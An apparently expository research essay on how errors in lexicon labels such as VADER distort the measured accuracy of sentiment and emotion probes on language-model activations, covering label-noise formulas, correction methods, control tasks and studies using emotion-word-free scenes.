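The main reason to test a sentiment probe on whole texts is that most people who use one want to apply it to whole texts. A probe can rank "wonderful" above "awful" and still fail on a long review, for example because its score drifts with the length of the text. Running VADER on such texts takes little compute, and its mistakes have different causes from the model's. A second language model used as a judge may make the same mistakes as the first, because both learned from similar text. If a probe shows no correlation with VADER on reviews full of words like "love" and "terrible", the researcher has good reason to look for a reversed sign, a wrong layer or a bug.

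Published studies that use VADER or another lexicon to score passages as the reference for a probe appear to be rare. Other studies use lexicons for different purposes. Sun and colleagues use VADER to score text that a model writes under steering, and Keeman uses it to look for emotion keywords in test passages. *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* compares VADER with its own embedding-based method. The paper reverses VADER's compound score to get an index of distress, then evaluates both this index and the embedding-based scores against clinical measures of depression and anxiety.

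The closest documented case is *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023), in which Marks, Abdullah and colleagues scored individual words rather than whole passages. They wanted to know whether a model's activations reflect the feedback it received in training. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for each text it writes, to train three small models to continue film reviews. The reward was the sum of the words' VADER scores, divided by five and limited to between -10 and +10. A review whose only scored words were "great" (3.1) and "horrible" (-2.5) would earn 0.6 / 5 = 0.12.

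In this experiment, the VADER scores are the ground truth. "Precious" earned a reward because its VADER score is 2.7, whether or not a reader would find it positive in context. The accuracy assumption is therefore true by design, and so is the matching assumption if the probe measures what the model learned about the reward. Neither assumption is true by design in a study of sentiment in an ordinary model.

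Marks and colleagues built the probe in four steps:

1. They found reviews that contained a VADER word and replaced the word to make a positive, a neutral and a negative version, along the lines of "That movie was great", "okay" and "awful".
2. They recorded activations at the replaced word in the five layers that training had changed most. A sparse autoencoder, which is a network that re-expresses an activation as a small number of active features, then processed these activations.
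3. They measured the distance between the positive and neutral versions, and between the negative and neutral versions. They gave the distance a plus sign for positive words and a minus sign for negative ones, and rescaled it to the range of the reward.
4. They trained a linear regression to predict this signed distance from the activations.

They then compared the predictions with the VADER scores of individual words. Their main measure was Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that the probe and VADER rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

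| Model | Kendall's tau | *p*-value | Positive words with the right sign | Negative words with the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.042 | 0.26 | 81.4% | 92.2% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.093 | 0.014 | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 | 0.48 | 76.4% | 84.2% |

Even the best tau, 0.093 for Pythia-160m, is weak. It means that the probe ranks about 55% of word pairs in the same order as VADER, where guessing would give 50%. An untrained regression scored -0.037. Marks and colleagues suggest that a linear probe may be unable to recover such fine-grained rewards from five layers, and they found larger errors for words that the trained model seldom wrote.

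The design may be another reason. The distance between the activations for "great" and "okay" reflects every difference between the two words, including how common and how formal they are, so it may not grow with the strength of the sentiment. The sign, by contrast, came from VADER during training. Unless the researchers kept the test words out of the training set, the high percentages in the last two columns partly measure how well the regression memorized the signs of those words.

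The probes' accuracy on signs is also hard to reconcile with their tau values. Suppose half the test words are positive, and a probe has the accuracy reported for Pythia-160m but orders words of the same sign at random. It would still rank most positive words above most negative ones, giving a tau of about 0.37, four times the reported value. The two figures may come from different sets of words, or from a set in which nearly all words have the same sign. The paper also lists eleven randomly chosen words for GPT-Neo-125m, and the probe ranks all six positive words above all five negative ones. Tau for those eleven words is above 0.5, compared with 0.023 for the full test.

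Researchers seldom use lexicons to label whole texts, probably in part because better labels often exist. *LiSeCo* (2024), which uses probes to control the text a model generates, trained its sentiment probes partly on Yelp and Amazon reviews. It labeled reviews with one or two stars as negative and those with four or five as not negative, and dropped those with three. Its other training texts, tweets and film reviews from IMDb, already had sentiment labels. Conversations with a chatbot seldom have star ratings, so researchers who study them have more reason to use VADER.

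## What errors in the labels do to a probe's measured accuracy

Under the accuracy assumption, most of a lexicon's labels are right, but many can still be wrong. For example, a classifier that used only LIWC word counts misjudged about a third of single sentences from film reviews. Wrong labels lower the measured accuracy of a probe that classifies those texts correctly and raise that of a probe that makes the same mistakes as the lexicon. The size of the error in measured accuracy depends on how often the lexicon is wrong and whether the probe is wrong on the same texts.

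The calculations below assume that half the texts are positive and half negative, and that the lexicon mislabels 20% of them. The 20% is an illustration, because a lexicon's error rate varies greatly with the kind of text.

### Random errors

Label errors are random if each correct label has the same probability *e* of being flipped, whatever the text, and systematic if they depend on some property of the text. VADER always gives the same text the same score, so all its errors are systematic. For example, it scores "Great, it's Monday again" as positive every time. These errors can still affect a probe's measured accuracy as random ones would, if the probe is wrong equally often on texts VADER labels correctly and texts VADER mislabels.

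Let *a* be the probe's true accuracy, which is the share of texts it labels correctly. The probe matches the lexicon when both are right, and also when both are wrong, because with two classes there is only one wrong label to give. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on a share *a*(1 − *e*) of the texts and both are wrong on a share (1 − *a*)*e*, so

measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

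Suppose a two-class task has labels that are 80% correct, with errors independent of the probe's. A probe with a true accuracy of 0.95 would then have an expected measured accuracy of 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77, and a perfect probe would score 0.80.

Rearranging the formula shows what random errors do to probes in general:

measured accuracy − 0.5 = (1 − 2*e*)(*a* − 0.5)

Label errors pull every score towards 0.5, the score for guessing. With *e* = 0.20, each score moves 40% of the way there. The errors don't change the order of two probes. For example, a probe with a true accuracy of 0.90 scores 0.74, and one with a true accuracy of 0.95 scores 0.77. AUROC follows the same formula under the same conditions, so a true AUROC of 0.95 also comes out at 0.77.

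Label errors shrink the gap between those two probes from 5 points to 3, so detecting it takes more texts. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) compare probes with McNemar's test, which uses only the texts that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong. They want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the two probes err independently, reaching that 80% takes about 440 correctly labelled texts, or about 1,220 with the lexicon's labels.

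A researcher who knows *e* can run the formula backwards:

*a* = (measured accuracy − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

With a measured accuracy of 0.77 and *e* = 0.20, this is 0.57 / 0.60 = 0.95. The step is legitimate only under some conditions:

- The error rate comes from the same kind of text as the test. A rate measured on tweets is no guide to transcripts.
- The error rate is well below 0.5. Close to 0.5 the denominator approaches zero, and a small mistake in *e* changes the answer enormously.
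- Either the lexicon or the probe is equally accurate on positive and negative texts. Otherwise the calculation needs a separate error rate for each class.
- Within each class, the probe's mistakes are independent of the lexicon's.

Independence is the condition most likely to fail, since some texts are hard for everyone. An identity that holds for any two-class test, with or without independence, makes the effect easy to calculate. If *b* is the share of texts on which probe and lexicon are both wrong, then

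measured accuracy = *a* − *e* + 2*b*

If the 95% probe's errors are independent of the label errors, *b*, the share of texts that both get wrong, is 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01. If a few sarcastic texts raise *b* to 0.02, the probe's measured accuracy is 0.79 instead of 0.77, and the inverted formula then gives 98% as its true accuracy.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, give an idea of how strongly mistakes can cluster. They trained a classifier that picks an answer from a list of options, such as the department that should handle a customer's message. A second labeller, a language model from another family, disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels. The classifier's answer differed from the reference label on 39.9% of those items and 12.2% of the others. Some of the 39.9% may be correct answers to mislabelled items, but hard items would produce the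 same pattern, and they keep label errors and classifier errors from being independent.

If a probe's errors are independent of the lexicon's, its measured accuracy cannot exceed 1 − *e*. A probe that matches 85% of the labels from a lexicon with a 20% error rate must therefore share some of the lexicon's mistakes, and applying the inverted formula to its score gives an impossible accuracy of 108%.

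### How systematic errors reverse a ranking

Suppose a second probe gives the lexicon's label on 98% of texts and the opposite label on the other 2%, so its measured accuracy is 98%. If it reverses the lexicon's correct and incorrect labels at the same rate, its true accuracy is 78.8%, because it copies a correct label on 0.98 × 0.80 = 78.4% of texts and reverses an incorrect one on 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.4%.

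| Probe | True accuracy | Measured against the lexicon |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 80% |
| Right 95% of the time, errors independent of the lexicon's | 95% | 77% |
| Copies the lexicon 98% of the time | 79% | 98% |

The least accurate of the three probes has the highest measured accuracy, 18 points above the perfect probe. It hardly matters whether the copying probe's 2% disagreement with the lexicon is spread evenly. Its true accuracy would be 82% if it disagreed only where the lexicon was wrong, and 78% if it disagreed only where the lexicon was right. The 77% for the better probe does depend on its errors being independent of the lexicon's.

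A probe that responds to individual sentiment words would behave much like VADER, even if it wasn't built to, because VADER responds to those words too.

If we assume nothing about how often the probe and the lexicon make the same mistakes, a measured accuracy only limits the true accuracy to a range. For measured accuracies between *e* and 1 − *e*, the true accuracy can be up to *e* lower or higher. If the lexicon is 80% accurate, a score of 77% is therefore compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 57% to 97%. Above 1 − *e*, the lower end is still the measured accuracy minus *e*, but the upper end falls as the measured accuracy rises, because a probe can match that many labels only by matching some wrong ones. A score of 98% limits the true accuracy to between 78% and 82%, and a probe that scores 100% is exactly as accurate as the lexicon.

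When a probe's agreement with the lexicon is low, a higher score usually means a better probe, because a probe at 55% can still improve a lot at detecting sentiment. As agreement nears its ceiling, further gains come increasingly from reproducing the lexicon's errors. A researcher who uses this score to choose among layers or training methods may therefore pick a worse probe each time.

### Correlations

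The same problem arises when a researcher compares scores instead of labels. Suppose a probe's scores correlate with the true sentiment of the texts at 0.9, and a lexicon's at 0.6. If all three sets of scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the probe's score is 0.9 times the true score plus an error, and the lexicon's is 0.6 times the true score plus an error. When the two errors are uncorrelated, the probe and the lexicon share only the true sentiment, so their scores correlate at 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and an excellent probe looks mediocre. Dividing 0.54 by the lexicon's 0.6 recovers the probe's 0.9, which is called correcting for attenuation.

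That division depends on uncorrelated errors, just as the inverted accuracy formula depends on independence. A probe whose output is just the lexicon's score plus unrelated noise can also correlate with the lexicon at 0.54, but its correlation with the truth is only 0.54 × 0.6 = 0.32. Agreement with the lexicon therefore can't distinguish the two probes.

The full range of possibilities is wider still. If the probe correlates with the lexicon at *p* and the lexicon with the truth at *q*, the correlation between probe and truth lies between

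*pq* − √((1 − *p*²)(1 − *q*²)) and *pq* + √((1 − *p*²)(1 − *q*²))

For *p* = 0.54 and *q* = 0.6, this is 0.324 ± 0.673, or about −0.35 to 0.997. The range is easier to see if each set of scores is drawn as an arrow, with the correlation between two sets equal to the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The lexicon's arrow is about 53 degrees from the truth's, and the probe's is about 57 degrees from the lexicon's. The angle between the probe's arrow and the truth's can therefore be anywhere between about 4 degrees, if both are on the same side of the lexicon's, and 110 degrees, if they are on opposite sides, which makes the correlation negative.

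A negative probe-truth correlation is implausible, because the probe would have to share the lexicon's errors while responding to real sentiment backwards. Values around 0.3 are quite plausible. A better lexicon narrows the range. With the correlation of 0.881 that Hutto and Gilbert reported for VADER on tweets, a probe-lexicon correlation of 0.54 allows a probe-truth correlation from 0.08 to 0.87. The two measured correlations, *p* and *q*, rule out a negative probe-truth correlation only if *p*² + *q*² is greater than 1. If the lexicon's correlation with the truth is 0.6, the probe's correlation with the lexicon has to be above 0.8.

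### Errors in training labels and errors in test labels

Researchers can use a lexicon to label the texts that a probe learns from, the texts that test it, or both. Errors in the training labels do less harm than one might expect. With the mean-difference method and random errors at rate *e*, the texts labelled positive are a mixture of (1 − *e*) truly positive and *e* truly negative ones, and the reverse holds for the texts labelled negative. Subtracting the two averages gives

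(1 − 2*e*) × (mean positive activation − mean negative activation)

*w* points in the same direction as with perfect labels but is shorter. In the earlier toy example, the true averages were (3, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 2), and *w* was (2, 0, −2). With 20% random errors, the averages become (2.6, 1, 0.4) and (1.4, 1, 1.6), and *w* becomes (1.2, 0, −1.2). The halfway cut-off falls in the same proportion, from 2 to 1.2, so the probe gives every text the same label as before.

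*Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) shows that this kind of classifier, which compares a text with the average of each class, is the best solution for a loss function designed for random label errors. The result describes averages over unlimited data. With a limited number of texts, the shorter difference between the class averages is harder to tell from chance variation. At *e* = 0.20, the researcher needs at least 2.8 times as many texts to find the direction equally well.

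Using a larger test set doesn't correct for errors in its labels. With a million texts, we would only measure more precisely that the probe with 95% accuracy matches 77% of the labels.

*Evaluation of Protein-protein Interaction Predictors with Noisy Partially Labeled Data Sets* (2015) separates the effect of wrong training labels from that of wrong test labels. The classifier had to find pairs of proteins that interact, and some pairs labelled as non-interacting did interact. When the researchers corrected only the test labels, the classifier performed about as well as one trained and tested on correct labels. The wrong training labels had therefore done little harm, and most of the apparent weakness came from the wrong test labels. A lexicon creates a similar problem when it labels a text neutral because it has no entry for the words that express the feeling. *Classification with Asymmetric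 Label Noise* (2013) also attributes many of the apparent mistakes of a nuclear particle classifier to wrong test labels.

Research on noisy labels normally keeps the test labels clean. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, says that a method's robustness is typically measured by its accuracy on clean, unseen examples. Findings that classifiers tolerate noisy labels are therefore about training labels, and they don't justify testing a probe against a noisy lexicon.

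Khan and Misri's experiment shows how much the kind of error in the training labels matters. They replaced some of the 2,818 training labels with wrong ones and tested on 1,065 items with unchanged labels. In the random condition, the wrong label could be any of the other options. In the systematic condition, it was always the option that well-trained models most often confuse with the right answer. They trained a language encoder called Laya and, for comparison, a classifier that uses only weighted counts of words and character sequences.

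| Errors in the training labels | Accuracy of Laya | Accuracy of the word-count classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 85.9% |
| 10% random | 86.7% | 82.8% |
| 20% random | 83.5% | 79.1% |
| 40% random | 78.1% | 66.4% |
| 20% systematic | 79.4% | 75.8% |

Random errors in 20% of the labels lowered Laya's accuracy by 3.4 points, and systematic errors in 20% lowered it by 7.4. By comparison, random errors in 20% of the test labels of a two-class task would lower a measured accuracy of 86.9% by almost 15 points. Systematic errors did more harm partly because they all pointed to one option. In a task with twelve topics, 40% random errors give each wrong topic less than 4% of the labels, so the right topic is still by far the most common label. Systematic errors in 40% of the labels all go to a single wrong topic, and they lowered the word-count classifier's accuracy by 35.1 points.

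These numbers don't transfer directly to sentiment probes. Training Laya changes all its weights, whereas training a probe leaves the language model's weights unchanged. Each noisy Laya result also comes from a single run on data that a language model wrote. Finally, when the only labels are positive and negative, a random error can only produce the opposite label. A lexicon's errors are systematic in that case because they occur on particular kinds of text.

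Large networks may also tolerate label errors partly because they have hidden layers, which a linear probe lacks. Umar, Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, trained image classifiers on partly wrong labels. In the largest networks, moderate noise hardly affected the information in the hidden layers, but it strongly affected the final scores computed from them. A linear probe also computes scores from hidden layers, as the last step of these networks does.

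Systematic errors in the training labels can change the direction that a probe learns. If a lexicon labels every sarcastic complaint as positive, the activations of those complaints are included in the average for positive texts, and collecting more texts adds more mislabeled complaints.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a possible case of this while testing probes on 113 datasets. One dataset, CoLA, contains sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. Probes trained on the original labels matched the majority vote about as often as those labels did. If the probes had averaged out the label errors completely, they should have matched the majority vote more often than the labels did, unless the task was too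 hard for them.

The sentences with disputed labels are more informative. On these, a classifier based on a single feature from a sparse autoencoder agreed with the majority most often. A probe with 128 such features came next, and logistic regression on the full activations was considerably worse. This order would be expected if probes with more freedom to fit the training labels also learned more of the labels' errors. The result isn't conclusive, because the language models may be wrong as well. An earlier check of CoLA with native speakers had found only 13% disagreement.

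If one lexicon supplies both the training and the test labels, the errors that the probe has learned count as correct answers.

### Correcting the estimate with a hand-labelled sample

A researcher can estimate a lexicon's error rate by labelling a random sample of the test texts by hand. If the lexicon got 40 of 200 texts wrong, the estimate of *e* is 0.20, and the inverted formula converts a measured accuracy of 77% into an estimated true accuracy of 95%.

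However, a sample of 200 texts gives *e* only to within about 5.5 percentage points. An error rate of 14.5% would put the probe's true accuracy at 88%, and one of 25.5% would put it above 100%. The correction also assumes independence.

Research on language models as judges uses a more general formula, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both present. There, a judge model marks another model's answers as right or wrong, and the aim is to recover the share that are really right. The judge's sensitivity is the share of right answers that it marks right, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong. The corrected accuracy, known as the Rogan-Gladen estimate, is

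*a* = (measured accuracy + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

When a probe is evaluated, the lexicon is the judge, and the probe's label counts as right if the lexicon agrees with it. If errors are independent, sensitivity and specificity both equal 1 − *e*, and the formula reduces to the earlier one. A researcher who uses the hand-labelled texts to measure both for the particular probe does not need to assume independence.

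This correction can fail for the probe that copies the lexicon. The lexicon agrees with that probe on nearly every text, whether the probe is right or wrong, so the sensitivity is 0.995 but the specificity is only 0.075. The formula's denominator is then 0.07. With exact values the formula still gives the correct accuracy of 79%. But a sample of 200 contains only about 42 texts on which the probe is wrong, so the estimated specificity could easily be 0.03 or 0.12, which would give a corrected accuracy of 40% or 87%.

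The same correction can produce impossible rates when the sample is very small. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a judge that checked whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The paper also warns that its labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which can bias the human labeller towards that verdict. For the same reason, anyone who labels texts to check a lexicon should not see the lexicon's score or the probe's.

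Error rates measured once for a lexicon may not be valid for every probe. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested a similar use of shared error rates, with a judge model, Mistral Large, grading two language models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates increased that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. One set of rates could not fit both models because the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones but did better on Qwen's. With separate rates for each model, the interval included the true difference, but it was too wide to show which model was more accurate, running from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

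When a lexicon is used to mark a probe's outputs right or wrong, the sensitivity and specificity of those marks will differ greatly between a probe that responds to words and one that responds to meaning, even on the same texts.

A researcher who has hand-labelled texts and can run the probe on them can score it directly against the hand labels, which is much simpler than correcting the lexicon-based score. For the 95% probe, direct scoring on 200 texts estimates accuracy to within about 3 points, while correcting the lexicon-based score with the error rate from the same texts estimates it only to within about 8. The correction is mainly useful to someone who cannot run the probe, such as a reader interpreting a published figure.

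Researchers can also combine the two sets of labels. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) simulated studies with 5,000 automatic labels and 200 manual ones, and found that corrected estimates of regression coefficients became more precise as the automatic classifier became more accurate. For accuracy, Fiedler favours PPI++, which takes the accuracy on the hand-labelled texts and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the automatic scores on the full test set and on the hand-labelled texts. In the biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, though by about 15 points instead of 4.8.

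The best fraction is small when the automatic labels are poor, so they add very little to the measurement of a good probe's accuracy. For the 95% probe and the lexicon with 20% errors, the best fraction is about 0.16. At that fraction, 200 hand labels combined with unlimited lexicon labels would be only about as informative as 221 hand labels alone.

Choosing between two probes takes fewer hand labels. In a two-class test, probes that agree on a text are both right or both wrong, so only the texts on which they disagree can show which is better. If the 95% probe makes its errors independently of the copying probe, the two disagree on about 24% of texts, and the 95% probe is right on about 84% of those. Hand-labeling a hundred of the texts on which they disagree would be enough to show that the 95% probe is better, reversing the lexicon's ranking.

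### Agreement that comes from text length

A reference label can correlate well with the truth for a reason that has little to do with the concept. Li, Wu and Cui (2026) found a clear example in *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, where they tried to predict the number of propositions, or minimal units of meaning, in a sentence. Three people had divided each of 6,093 Wikipedia sentences into propositions. The researchers compared the human counts with those from CPIDR, a rule-based counter that uses parts of speech, and with predictions from linear probes on sentence embeddings (vectors that represent a whole sentence).

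Longer sentences contain more propositions, so any method that tracks length will appear to count them. Li and colleagues therefore also calculated correlations with length held constant, and checked how often each method correctly ordered two sentences of the same length, where guessing would give 50%.

| Method | Correlation with human counts | With length held constant | Same-length pairs in the right order |
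|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 0.810 | −0.042 | not applicable |
| CPIDR | 0.659 | −0.179 | 41.6% |
| Three linear probes | 0.768 to 0.827 | 0.399 to 0.490 | 66.9% to 71.0% |

CPIDR does worse than guessing among sentences of equal length, although its raw correlation of 0.659 makes it look like a usable reference. The probes' advantage isn't visible in the raw figures either, because counting tokens beats two of the three probes.

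Suppose a researcher had no human counts and used CPIDR as ground truth. The usual formula for partial correlation, applied to the figures in the table, implies that CPIDR correlates with sentence length at about 0.88. A probe that measured only length would therefore score about 0.88 against CPIDR, while a perfect probe, which matched the human counts exactly, would score 0.659. The ranking would be reversed, as it was with the copying probe.

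The human counts also contain errors. Two annotators' counts correlated at 0.735 on average, while one probe's counts correlated with the reference counts at 0.827. If each annotator's count is the truth plus an independent error, each correlates with the truth at √0.735, or about 0.86, so an accurate probe can agree with one annotator more closely than a second annotator does. The probe's higher correlation therefore doesn't show that it counts better than people, and Li and colleagues conclude that it is on a par with human agreement, not above it.

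Their probes use sentence embeddings, not the activations of a language model that generates text, and concern propositions, so the results don't show how much length distorts comparisons with a sentiment lexicon. This is worth checking for VADER because its scores for long texts cluster near −1 and +1. If a probe's scores also grow more extreme with length, it could agree with VADER partly for that reason. Testing whether the probe and VADER rank pairs of equal-length texts in the same order would remove that source of agreement, though both could still be responding to the same words.

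## Whether agreement shows detection of meaning or of words

A probe that responds only to sentiment words can agree with VADER at least as closely as one that follows the meaning of a text, so agreement can't test the independence assumption. Researchers have instead measured how easily probes memorise words, removed words that give away the answer from the test texts, and written texts whose words suggest the wrong answer.

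### Memorising words

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) illustrates the problem with the word "walk". A probe for parts of speech could learn that "walk" goes with the label "verb" without using anything about the word's role in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this kind of memorising. They applied it to ELMo, a language model from 2018:

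1. They gave every distinct word a random part of speech. "Walk" might become a number, for example, and "the" an adverb.
2. They labelled every occurrence of a word with its random part of speech, whatever the sentence.
3. They trained a probe on these labels and tested it on new sentences.

Grammar doesn't help a probe with a control task, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

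| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random parts of speech | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear with fewer free weights, first layer | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The neural network beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real task, and it learned nearly all of the random labels. Even the linear probe got 71% of the random labels right.

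Like a control task, a lexicon gives each word a fixed label. VADER scores "good" at 1.9 in every sentence, so a probe can learn the score just by recognising the word. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table, which returns a word's label from the training texts, or the most common label if the word is new. A lexicon is also a lookup table, with people's ratings as the labels.

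VADER's lexicon is small enough that a linear probe could memorise its labels. A linear classifier with *d* weights can usually fit random two-way labels for up to about 2*d* vectors. A Llama-3-8B activation has 4,096 numbers, so the limit is about 8,200 vectors, enough for one vector for each of VADER's roughly 7,500 entries.

To check how much a sentiment probe relies on memorising each word's score, a researcher can shuffle VADER's scores among its words and train a second probe on the shuffled scores. If the second probe predicts the shuffled scores almost as well as the first predicts the original ones, the first probe's agreement with VADER may be mostly memorising. If the second probe does much worse, the activations probably arrange words by sentiment.

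Even then, the first probe may ignore context, because VADER's word scores are assigned without it. A probe that has learned what "wonderful" and "delightful" have in common can score "superb" correctly and still score "The bakery has closed for good" as positive. A control task can show whether a probe has memorised words or generalises to new ones, but not whether it detects the meaning of a sentence or only the words in it.

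Accuracy on a control task depends on the model as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control-task accuracy dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one. In ELMo, by contrast, the linear probe's accuracy on random labels rose from 71.2% to 75.7% when the layers above the word vectors were untrained. A low score can therefore mean that individual words are hard to identify from the activations, rather than that the probe is unable to memorise.

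### Scenes without emotion words

A more direct test uses emotional text without emotion words. *Whether, Not Which* does this with 96 short scenes like the one with the urn, which convey an emotion only through events and behaviour. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote them to cover eight emotions in three kinds of situation each. Grief, for example, follows a death, the ruin of a career or the end of a relationship. Keeman also wrote 96 neutral scenes on the same topics and collected 80 ordinary texts with explicit emotion words.

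The experiment used base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. Each prompt contained two worked examples, followed by a scene whose emotion the model had to name. Keeman trained logistic regression probes on every layer's activation just before the answer. The figures below are AUROCs.

| Model | Emotional or neutral, without emotion words | Which emotion, with emotion words | Which emotion, without emotion words | Which emotion, trained with emotion words and tested without |
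|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruct | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.809 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.852 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.925 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.927 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruct | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.921 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.943 |

Probes separated emotional from neutral scenes perfectly or almost perfectly in all six models (two of the paper's tables give 0.999 for the instruct version of Gemma). They reached this level within the first 9% to 38% of the layers. Without emotion words, the AUROC for identifying the specific emotion dropped by 1.1% to 6.6%. Keeman concludes that models detect emotional content without needing emotion words, but partly rely on such words to tell which emotion it is.

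The last column matters most for probes in general, because researchers usually train them on texts full of emotion words. A probe that had learned only those words would have an AUROC near 0.5 on Keeman's scenes, which lack them. (Keeman's chance level of 12.5% is for accuracy with eight classes.) The actual values of 0.81 to 0.94 are good evidence that such probes detect more than the names of emotions. But they are lower than the values for probes trained on the scenes themselves, especially in the smallest model, so part of what the probes learned from ordinary texts was probably specific to emotion words.

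The perfect separation of emotional and neutral scenes is harder to interpret. The emotional scenes were more vivid than the neutral ones, so Keeman wrote 24 more neutral scenes with rich detail about subjects such as watchmaking and tidal flats. The probe for the instruct version of Llama-3.2-1B gave them an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional and classified none as emotional. Vividness alone therefore doesn't explain the result.

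The vocabulary of the situations might still explain the result, since a description of a tidal flat shares few words with a story about betrayal. Keeman searched the scenes for fixed lists of about 20 to 25 words for each of six emotions, and about 35 words each for positive and negative sentiment, to show that they contain no telltale words. But a probe trained on the scenes can learn clues that aren't on these lists. A fairer comparison, which Keeman doesn't report, would be a word-count classifier trained on the same scenes. It might learn that words such as "withdrawal" or "hospital" tend to occur in the emotional ones.

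The vivid neutral scenes provide some evidence against a purely word-based explanation. In the earliest layer, where Keeman describes the probe as "effectively a bag-of-words classifier" (one that ignores word order), the probe assigned these scenes an average probability of 0.32 of being emotional, and some scored above 0.5. By layer 10, the average had fallen to 0.04. The later layers apparently correct mistakes that come from individual words.

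Keeman also tried to separate emotion from topic by checking whether activations for the same emotion were similar across situations. None of the 48 tests was significant after correction for multiple testing, but the study had too few scenes to detect effects of the size observed. In four of the six models, the activations grouped more strongly by whether a text contained emotion words than by emotion.

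### VADER on the same kind of scene

*AIPsy-Affect* extends Keeman's collection to 480 items. It has 192 emotional scenes, 192 neutral scenes, each matched to one of these, 48 milder emotional scenes, and 48 vivid but unemotional descriptions, such as one of a lathe cutting brass. In one emotional scene, a man learns that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund in six withdrawals over nine months. He picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again. In the matched neutral scene, the fund has received six automatic deposits over nine months and grown by 4%. The man enters the figures in a spreadsheet.

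VADER's scores differed significantly between the emotional and neutral scenes, even though the scenes contain no words that name an emotion. Keeman reports a Mann–Whitney *U* of 11,500.5, the number of emotional–neutral pairs in which the emotional scene scored higher. There are 192 × 192 = 36,864 pairs, so the emotional scene scored higher in 31% of them and lower in 69%. Using a low VADER score as a sign of emotion would therefore give an AUROC of 0.69.

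Keeman contrasts VADER with a small neural network that is trained to classify emotions and takes context into account. But the network's *U* of 27,032 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.73, only slightly better than VADER's 0.69. Since VADER reaches that score without training on these scenes, a word-count classifier trained on them might well do considerably better, which makes the lack of that baseline more important.

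VADER's score doesn't track emotion, though. By the same calculation, it separates descriptions of things like lathes from the ordinary neutral scenes with an AUROC of 0.68. Keeman looked up the 441 words in the scenes that have strong VADER scores and found that none named an emotion. The most common were "hand" (40 times), "block" (23), "clean" (16), "like" (12), "clear" (11) and "wrong" (10). "Death" and "died" occurred eight times each. They are obvious clues to an emotion, so a text without emotion words can still contain words that reveal the emotion.

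For six of the eight emotions, VADER's median score had the wrong sign:

| Emotion | Expected sign | Median VADER score |
|---|---|---|
| Amazement | positive | -0.450 |
| Vigilance | positive | -0.226 |
| Admiration | positive | -0.190 |
| Rage | negative | 0.044 |
| Grief | negative | 0.058 |
| Loathing | negative | 0.070 |

Keeman calls vigilance "neutral-positive", which is debatable for a state of watching for danger. The medians for rage, grief and loathing are close to zero, and the median for rage falls within VADER's neutral range. These three results look more like a failure to detect anything than a reversal.

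The results for amazement and admiration are more striking. All the scenes involve situations such as financial betrayal, medical failure or caring for a relative. The pleasant scenes end well, but they probably still contain many words about the trouble that the characters escaped. With VADER as the reference, a valence probe that correctly classified amazement as pleasant would count as wrong on at least half of the amazement scenes.

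These figures don't estimate how often VADER is wrong on ordinary texts, because Keeman used VADER to screen the scenes. He used it to find strongly emotional adjectives that a list of emotion words had missed, then rewrote the scenes that contained them. This removed some of the words that VADER could have scored correctly, so the poor results are partly due to the rewriting. The significant difference between emotional and neutral scenes is more impressive because it remained after the rewriting.

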